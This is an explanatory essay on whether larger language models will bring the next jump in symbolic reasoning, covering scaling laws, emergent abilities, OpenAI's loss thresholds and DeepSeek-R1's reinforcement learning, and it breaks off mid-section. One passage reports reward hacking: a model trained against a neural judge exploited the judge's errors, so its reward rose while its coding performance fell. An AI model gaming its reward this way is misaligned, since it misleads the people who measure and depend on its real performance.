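# Whether larger AI models will bring the next jump in symbolic reasoning, how large they would need to be, and whether public funders should pay for them

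## What model size, symbolic reasoning and a step change mean

Scaling, in AI research, means making a model larger and training it on more data with more computing power. Developers have greatly scaled up language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the larger models have shown abilities that small ones lacked. Some researchers expect further scaling to bring the next sudden improvement in symbolic reasoning (arithmetic, logic, algebra and formal proof). Others attribute progress to training methods and longer thinking, or hold that no model will be large enough without built-in symbolic machinery. The question matters to governments and foundations because the largest models cost far more than an ordinary research grant, and someone has to decide whether to spend public money on them.

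### Size, training and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has two sizes, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses for one token. For example, a model that stores a trillion parameters and uses fifty billion per token needs enough memory for the full trillion, but does roughly as much arithmetic as a dense model with fifty billion.

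Pretraining is the first training stage. The developer feeds the network a very large body of text and code, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The number of training tokens measures how much text the network processes. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

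The usual measure of success is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. It is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, and lower is better. The error on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true token. This is about 0.69 for a probability of one half, about 2.30 for one in ten, and zero for certainty. An average of 1.94 corresponds to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Scores are only comparable when measured on the same text. OpenAI measures its models on its own code, where recent ones score below 0.8, and that figure can't be compared with a score on web pages.

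Models are now also trained after pretraining. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as sums or coding tasks with tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Pretraining loss also does not reflect inference compute, the computation used when the model answers. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought (intermediate steps before the answer) or by making many attempts. According to OpenAI, chain of thought drastically raises capability without changing perplexity.

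### The scaling law

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as models and data sets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with one formula:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss is the sum of a floor E, a penalty for having too few parameters and a penalty for training on too little text. The floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit, usually called Chinchilla after the model that came out of it, has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of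 the parameter penalty, and halving that penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter requires roughly two operations per token when the network makes its prediction and four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with a detailed count for six models, and the detailed count was between 1 percent lower and 10 percent higher than the rule's estimate. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters, since idle ones aren't used in the arithmetic.

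With a fixed amount of compute, training a bigger network therefore means using less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any new compute into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly threefold each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an existing 280-billion-parameter model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

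| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by the 6ND rule | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss by the 2022 formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests, and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. So "larger" has no single meaning here. Gopher has four times as many parameters, the two models used nearly the same amount of compute, and Chinchilla has the lower loss.

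The constants in the formula are historical, and some were inaccurate when first published. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the data points off a chart in the 2022 paper and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Part of the difference from the original values came from rounding (the original β was 0.2849, which the paper printed as 0.28), and the rest came from the original fitting program stopping too early.

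These slips can change an answer completely. Suppose a developer has only the 300 billion tokens used to train Gopher and wants to match Chinchilla's loss by adding parameters. With the published constants, no number of parameters is enough, because the data penalty alone (0.251) exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties combined (0.247). With the refitted constants, about 2.2 trillion parameters would be enough.

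The fitted constants also vary with the training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a public collection of web text, required the two exponents to be equal, and got about 0.353. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters has changed least. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2 percent, but that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under all three.

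Long extrapolations are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for alternative constants that match the data at least as well as those chosen by the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated. Any estimate of the necessary model size based on such a curve has the same uncertainty, and it also depends on what a model can do at a given loss.

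Developers have also moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more data than it recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Better algorithms and cleaner data also make it possible to reach the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers allow for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for such improvements.

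A newer or more capable model need not be larger in any of these senses. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Pretraining loss can also be a misleading guide to capability. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on an index of capability. The difference is that o3 had gone through heavy reinforcement learning.

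### Symbolic reasoning

Symbolic reasoning means deriving results by applying explicit rules to symbols, where each step is either valid or not. Long multiplication is a familiar case. To work out 347 × 26, we first multiply 347 by 6. Seven sixes are 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. Four sixes are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so we write 8 and carry 2. Three sixes are 18, and the carried 2 makes 20, so the first line is 2082. The second line, 347 × 20, is 6940, and the two lines add up to 9022. Someone who forgets the carried 4 gets 2042 on the first line and 8982 at the end, which is wrong even though it is within half a percent of the right answer. A single invalid step makes a derivation fail, whereas a news summary can be slightly worse than another and still be useful. The rules also work for numbers of any length, so the accuracy of a system that has learned them should not drop sharply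 when the numbers are longer than those it practised on.

A language model can calculate that 347 × 26 is 9022 in several ways. It can write out the partial products as a chain of thought, predicting each digit as it would any other token. Nothing outside the model then catches a dropped carry. It can also write the expression 347*26 for an interpreter to run and return the result. This makes the arithmetic as reliable as the interpreter, but the model can still write the wrong expression, such as a multiplication for a word problem that needs division.

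The strictest arrangement uses a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof. The model has to find the proof and write both the statement and the proof in the software's language. The software rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that it expresses the intended question. A system that combines a neural network with an explicit symbolic component, such as a solver or a proof assistant, is called neurosymbolic.

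These arrangements can also be combined. A developer can use a proof assistant during training to reward valid proofs, then release a model that answers in plain text without a checker. If a larger model multiplies longer numbers correctly in its own text, with the training otherwise unchanged, the improvement is evidence for scaling. An improvement that comes from giving the model an interpreter is very little evidence for it.

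### Step changes and thresholds

A step change is a rise in ability much faster than the earlier trend predicts. If a test score rises three points with each of four tenfold increases in training compute, and then forty points with the fifth, the last rise is a step change. An emergent ability is nearly absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and its threshold is the size, compute or loss at which it first appears. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a big model trained briefly, so a threshold in loss does not correspond to a single number of parameters.

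A one-off jump raises the level of performance but leaves the later rate of progress unchanged, whereas a lasting change of pace alters the rate itself. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a change of pace, with OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on the chart's horizontal axis. If a company skips several sizes and releases a model with a hundred times the compute of its last one, scores may leap when plotted against time but follow a smooth line when plotted against compute.

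Whether progress appears to have accelerated can also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures from about the time reasoning models appeared, but a single straight line best fitted an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Even where there is an acceleration, its timing does not identify its cause, because inference compute, reinforcement learning and the use of written reasoning all increased within the same few months.

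The scaling law has no steps, because each penalty shrinks smoothly. It also has no term for arithmetic or proof. If a step change in reasoning does come from size, it has to arise in the relation between loss and ability, which the formula does not describe. OpenAI acknowledges that new capabilities appeared in its own models as loss fell, and that it was not clear beforehand which ones would appear at which loss.

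### Three claims that can come apart

People who would leave large models to private companies often argue that the next jump will come from size, that nobody knows what size, and that public funders should therefore spend their money elsewhere. Each of these three claims can be true without the others.

The size claim is that the next step change in symbolic reasoning will come from larger models. This could be true even if we knew how large they had to be. If results from small models forecast the ability well, the jump would still come from scale, and a funder could estimate the price in advance. The claim could also be true even if public funders had excellent reasons to pay for the larger models.

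The threshold claim is that nobody can say in advance how large a model must be. This could be true even if the size claim is false. Models may become reliable at long derivations at some unknown size, while a new training method achieves the same reliability sooner with models no larger than today's. Uncertainty about the threshold does not settle the funding question, because it makes buying one very large model a gamble but also raises the value of careful public experiments on the sizes at which abilities appear.

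The funding claim is that public funders should not compete with companies to build the largest models. It rests mainly on additionality, which is what a grant brings about that would not have happened otherwise. If companies will build these models anyway, a public copy adds little, whether the next jump comes from size, training methods or symbolic machinery. But the funding claim could be wrong even if the other two claims are right. If companies keep their largest models closed, a publicly funded model might be the only one of that size whose internal workings outside scientists could study, and the grant would then support research that companies would not have made possible.

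## The case that larger models will bring the next jump

People who expect scale to bring the next jump in symbolic reasoning usually argue that pretraining loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, and that models gain new abilities as it falls. They see no clear signs of either trend stopping, so they expect further scaling to bring further jumps, including some in arithmetic, algebra and proof. This argument needs no theory of how reasoning works, but because it extrapolates from past results, it is only as strong as the evidence for them. It also requires "scale" to mean the same thing at every step.

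### The bitter lesson

The oldest evidence predates today's language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this mostly to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers nonetheless tend to work as if their computing power were constant. If it were, building in expert knowledge would be the main way to improve a system. That approach helps for a while and then reaches a plateau, and meanwhile cheaper computation improves some cruder method.

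His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed edge detectors for neural networks.

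For symbolic reasoning, the lesson is that researchers shouldn't build the rules of algebra or logic into a model by hand, because a general method with enough computation will find them. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, but he doesn't say that the computation should go into more parameters. Search uses computation while the system is choosing an answer, which in a language model would be inference compute. The 1997 chess program was strong because it examined so many positions, with little help from learning. The essay therefore supports longer thinking as a route to the next jump as much as it supports a larger network.

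### Arithmetic and toy symbol tasks in 2022

The evidence that size itself helps comes mainly from the language models of 2020 to 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) surveyed examples of emergent abilities from earlier research, and arithmetic was among the clearest. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The ability to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers appeared only at 175 billion. Nobody had trained these models specifically for arithmetic. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, and the models had to continue the pattern.

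The survey also reports that GPT-3, even at 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters and without the major changes they had suggested, and it beat chance. So failure at today's size is weak evidence about what a larger model will do, and a redesign that seems necessary may not be.

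*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on two toy problems that are symbolic in the narrow sense. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the other, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others had not. The prompt contained a few examples with every step written out, and the model only had to repeat those steps with new names. PaLM's scores on the letter task, in percent correct, were as follows.

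| PaLM parameters | Two words, answer only | Two words, chain of thought | Three words, chain of thought | Four words, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.6 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 62 billion | 6.8 | 85.0 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| 540 billion | 7.6 | 99.4 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

The examples in the prompt had only two words, so the last two columns show how well each model extended the procedure to longer inputs. Larger models did far better there. The scores for direct answers hardly change with size, even though the largest model has almost seventy times as many parameters as the smallest, so the jump needed both size and written steps.

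Wei and colleagues concluded that this kind of symbol manipulation arises only at about 100 billion parameters. The 62-billion model's 85 percent does not fit that well, and the apparent threshold clearly depends on the length of the name and the score that counts as success. Whether such jumps are partly an effect of scoring is a separate dispute. Wei and colleagues also read 45 wrong answers that the 62-billion model had given to mathematical word problems. The 540-billion model corrected 12 of the 18 in which a step was missing, but only 6 of the 20 in which the smaller model had misunderstood the question. The sample is tiny, but size seems to have helped with missing steps, which ruin a derivation.

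These thresholds varied with the model and how it was trained, however. LaMDA, another Google model, needed 68 billion parameters to improve on an arithmetic test where GPT-3 had improved at 13 billion. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, even though PaLM used less training compute than either. Following written instructions first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The most extreme case is addition, where training models to write out intermediate results began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million parameters. GPT-3 managed four or five digits from a prompt at more than 4,000 times that size.

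Wei and colleagues rightly concluded in their survey that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed. They thought better data, architectures and training could lower it. They also allowed that some abilities might never emerge, or might emerge but plateau below the desired level. The 2022 results are good evidence that enlarging a model, with little else changed, can suddenly improve its symbolic reasoning, but much weaker evidence that a larger model is the only way to get that improvement.

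### Pachocki's argument from loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the fullest current statement of the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He frames it in terms of log-perplexity rather than model size. He argues that pretraining gives a model latent capabilities, which developers then draw out with prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning. In answer to those who credit reasoning models to new training methods, he writes that GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, which motivated OpenAI to develop the ability and build reasoning models.

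OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki ties these abilities to particular values. The last column converts each value into the number of equally likely tokens the model would in effect be choosing among.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability | Equally likely tokens |
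|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 2.7 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain of thought | 2.5 |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Under 2.3 |
| About 0.76 | A model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results | 2.1 |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, not specified | 2.0 |

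The small difference between 2.5 and 2.1 has a large effect because the error is per token and adds up over a text. The error falls by 0.15 per token, from 0.91 to 0.76, which is 15 over a hundred tokens. The better model would therefore typically give the true passage a probability millions of times higher (e^15 is about 3.3 million). A long derivation also depends on many successive steps, so it is at least plausible that small gains in prediction matter more there than in casual conversation. This is only an analogy, though, because the measurement concerns OpenAI's code, and predicting someone else's code is different from finding a proof.

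The entry at 0.76 matters most for symbolic reasoning. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki reports that the groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to a model at about the 0.76 level, and that he and his colleagues then got solutions to questions they had long thought about, one after another, in a single chat thread. He takes this as a precedent for equally sudden progress elsewhere.

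Pachocki admits that nobody could foresee these thresholds. He expects transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. His argument therefore predicts a jump in some ability, but not specifically in symbolic reasoning. That conclusion requires the further assumption that mathematics, having improved so much below 0.8, will improve again at the next stage. This is a reasonable guess, but it does not follow from the loss curve.

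Thresholds may be more predictable than this suggests. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned roughly a hundred tasks during training. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order, and was often high even between models from different developers. If this holds for much larger models, researchers could predict which of two known skills a model will learn first, but they still could not predict how much compute the next skill needs or foresee a skill that nobody has thought to test.

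Pachocki lists four weaknesses in his measure:

- Companies use different training data and different test sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows how high the floor is.

The comparison problem looks solvable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test set, with the text split into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. The unknown floor is a more serious problem for the argument. Pachocki expects visible progress in loss to slow near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but then a flattening curve would no longer count against him, since he could read it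 as a sign that bigger leaps are coming. To keep the claim testable, someone would have to specify in advance which abilities to expect.

Thezvi's more basic objection is that almost everything about OpenAI's models improves with time, so the fact that loss fell as mathematics improved doesn't show that one caused the other. There is some reason to doubt that it did, since loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while reasoning improved a great deal. Pachocki's distinction between creating capabilities and drawing them out is consistent with this if the abilities were latent in GPT-4 and later training drew them out. However, any ability that a developer eventually gets from a base model would then count as latent. Loss would set a limit on what further training can achieve, but nobody could work out that limit from the loss.

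### Whether the trend is stopping

The remaining premise is that there is no evidence yet that scaling has run out. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. LeCun has founded a company to pursue a different design. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field had returned to an age of research. Neither man, as quoted, cites a measurement in which a larger model failed to improve.

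Scaling paused in 2025, and many people thought it had ended. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed users, and then GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute. Transformer attributed this to a shortage of chips and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Another such step would have required about 10^27 operations and, by one analyst's estimate, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. If this explanation is right, the pause had more to do with the resources scaling required in 2025 than with whether scaling works. OpenAI's later figures, which show losses falling below 0.8, support the same explanation.

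Cost is still a difficulty for the argument. The exponents in scaling laws are small, which Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats as a sign of poor efficiency. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, halving the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters and too little data takes about 90 times the compute, even when a developer divides it optimally between the two. Under the refitted constants, it takes about 50 times. Loss falls predictably with scale, but a modest improvement is very expensive. Whether it is worth the money depends on what abilities it brings, which nobody can predict.

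### Why a larger network might learn what a smaller one cannot

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a mechanism that makes the extrapolation more convincing. They start from the scaling law. If it holds, a model of fixed size cannot get below a certain loss even with unlimited text, because the penalty for having too few parameters remains. With the Chinchilla constants, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, however long it trained. With the refitted constants, the limit is about 11 billion. Huang and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold with unlimited data, and they use this argument only to motivate their experiments.

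To find out what smaller models miss, the researchers first studied a simple network that had to learn 32 regression tasks at once, some common and some rare. The network had room for a limited number of features (the patterns it uses to make predictions). They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is how often the task occurs multiplied by how much the feature contributes to solving it.

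Suppose, for example, that one task makes up 90 percent of the data and has four features that contribute 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Another makes up 10 percent and has a single feature that contributes 1. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the features' utilities are 0.9, 0.45, 0.18 and 0.045 for the common task and 0.1 for the rare one. A network with room for three features uses all three for the common task and fails the rare one completely. With room for four, it solves the rare task perfectly, yet its total error falls by only about 6 percent of the starting value, less than the drop from adding the third feature. Overall loss can therefore improve without a visible jump while a particular ability goes from absent to complete, as the scaling argument requires.

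Training may not produce the best network possible at a given width. It adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples. A narrow network never fully learns the common tasks, so they keep causing large updates that overwrite what it learned from the last rare example. A wide network learns the common tasks, so these updates shrink and some of what it learned about the rare task remains when that task next appears. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for many steps and then supplied the missing examples all at once, which left its overall frequency unchanged. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones far more.

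They then trained real language models, using the open OLMo design, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The training data was up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two items in a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Random tokens from the vocabulary stood for the numbers, so the models could not rely on arithmetic they had seen elsewhere. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing. They varied how often the training examples appeared, from roughly a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches.

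Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also answered unseen test examples correctly, so they had learned the rule and not just the training examples. In modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only at higher frequencies. In grokking, a model first memorises its examples and much later begins to apply the rule to new ones. The researchers also looked at the direction in which each batch pushed a set of relevant neurons. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text kept pushing these neurons more or less at random along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the push from ordinary text was almost unrelated to that direction, and the task's own signal got through.

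This is direct evidence that size can matter for learning a rule about symbols when the data are the same, but it has limits, most of which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, they tested only two tasks, and they present interference as one explanation among several. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another, from a team at MIT, that links scaling laws to the way networks pack more concepts into their internal space than it has dimensions. The tasks were also very short, with two symbols and an answer per question, whereas a proof may need hundreds of dependent steps. The larger networks were mainly wider, and all but the smallest model had the same number of layers. Wei and colleagues suggested in their survey that a model may need more layers to complete a derivation with more steps without writing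 anything down, and extra width would not supply them.

### Lower loss without more parameters

The size claim is about parameters, but Pachocki's argument is about loss, which can fall without more parameters. Chinchilla, for example, has a lower loss than the much larger Gopher. So even if every value in Pachocki's table marks a true threshold, a model could cross one without being larger than the model before it.

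His own account of recent progress supports this. OpenAI's losses fell steeply in 2026, and he attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation. He does not say how much was due to bigger networks and how much to better methods. He expects particularly important contributions from AI systems doing research on pretraining algorithms, and thinks they could produce many advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. If such advances take OpenAI to 0.70, they will confirm his claim about loss but not his claim about size. Those systems would still need compute to search for ideas and test them, but that is different from using it to build the largest possible model.

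Huang and colleagues give the size claim firmer support, because their mechanism involves the network's capacity. If a model is too small for its mixture of data, it may never learn the rare tasks, even with more of the same mixture. But their results also suggest a cheaper remedy, which is to make the rare task more common in the data. In the numerical example above, raising the second task from 10 to 20 percent of the data lifts its utility to 0.2, ahead of the common task's third feature at 0.16. A network with room for only three features then learns the second task but drops the common task's third feature.

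This remedy suits symbolic reasoning unusually well. A program can generate as many sums or logic exercises as a developer wants, with correct answers, and a proof assistant can check formal proofs, so training can include many examples of skills that are scarce on the web. The best reply in favour of size is that developers can only add examples of skills that someone has already identified. Research mathematics may depend on many rare skills that nobody has listed, and a larger model could learn them from ordinary text. Size would then be most valuable for the least predictable abilities, and least necessary for arithmetic and formal logic, where developers already know how to generate and check examples.

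## The case that training methods and thinking time matter more than size

People who think training methods and thinking time matter more than size point to models like OpenAI's o3, which is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite its worse pretraining loss. They argue that the largest gains in reasoning from late 2024 through 2025 came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and from inference compute, in models no larger than their predecessors. The timing is consistent with this explanation. When Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning models and older ones, it found that reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast, including on an index of mathematics tests. But several things changed in those months, so the best evidence comes from a developer that changed the training but kept the same network.

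### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented such a case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture of experts with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, and trained it on questions whose answers a program could check. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a chain of thought before every answer.
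2. A program checked the results. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers in the required format.
3. For each question, the algorithm measured how far each answer's reward lay above or below the average of its group of 16, in standard deviations.
4. The algorithm adjusted the parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. It limited the size of each adjustment and penalised the model for straying far from a recent copy of itself.

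Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its weight rises to +3.87, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

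The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. A plausible reason is that answers that include checking are right more often, so training reinforces the checking along with everything else in a correct answer.

Mathematics and code suit this method because answers are quick to check. By contrast, Epoch AI notes, a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher can take minutes per attempt, so rewards are scarce. Epoch AI also expects the method to work best where the pretraining data already contain a lot of relevant material.

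The check also has to be hard to fool. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge reasoning, because the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors. When it used one to score helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A rule that checks only the final number also gives full reward to a derivation with two errors that cancel out. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it checks every step.

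### What DeepSeek-R1 gained without growing

This run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

At step 8,200 of the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model also began using the word "wait" much more often after step 8,000. DeepSeek describes this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink, but the higher limit may explain part of the increase.

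DeepSeek then added readable examples, general tasks and more reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, is the natural comparison because it has the same base and size. Scores are in percent.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 43.2 | 78.8 |
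| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The gains are largest where a program can check answers quickly. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run, and the software engineering score rose by only seven points. Paraphrased versions of some older contest problems may have been in the training data, because DeepSeek's filters could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 3.3 for V3.

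R1's reinforcement stage was cheap: DeepSeek put its cost at $294,000, about a twentieth of the pretraining bill, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated at about $5 million. Epoch had earlier estimated the reinforcement stage at about $1 million, but it had to guess how many answers DeepSeek sampled per step, and assumed 65,536 when the true number was 512. These figures cover computing time only and leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

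### How computation at answer time becomes accuracy

R1 costs more to use than V3 because its answers are long. It solved 61.8 percent of 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The extra length lets the model write down an intermediate result, test it and go back if it is wrong.

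Another way to use computation is to make many separate attempts and take the most common answer. If each attempt is right 60 percent of the time and there is only one tempting wrong answer, a vote among 25 independent attempts is right about 85 percent of the time. If each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to about 15 percent, so in this case voting makes a weak model worse. In DeepSeek's tests on AIME 2024, voting raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, while a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

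With a reliable checker, a system needs only one correct attempt. If it finds a valid proof in 2 percent of its attempts, it has about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one in 64 tries, and a proof assistant can identify it. This gives formal mathematics a large advantage over subjects in which someone has to judge which answer is right.

Search uses the computation more selectively, by extending several partial solutions, scoring them and continuing from the most promising. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces this approach to games. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to score positions, and it played Go at a superhuman level while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program. According to Epoch AI, such search had brought only modest gains in language models before reinforcement learning took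 off.

### Why longer reasoning might lower the threshold

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also offer a theory of how thinking time can substitute for size. They treat reasoning as a walk through skills the model learned in training. A task requires a certain number of skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model has some probability of choosing the right next skill and some probability of applying it successfully. Multiplying the two gives q, the probability of making progress in one step.

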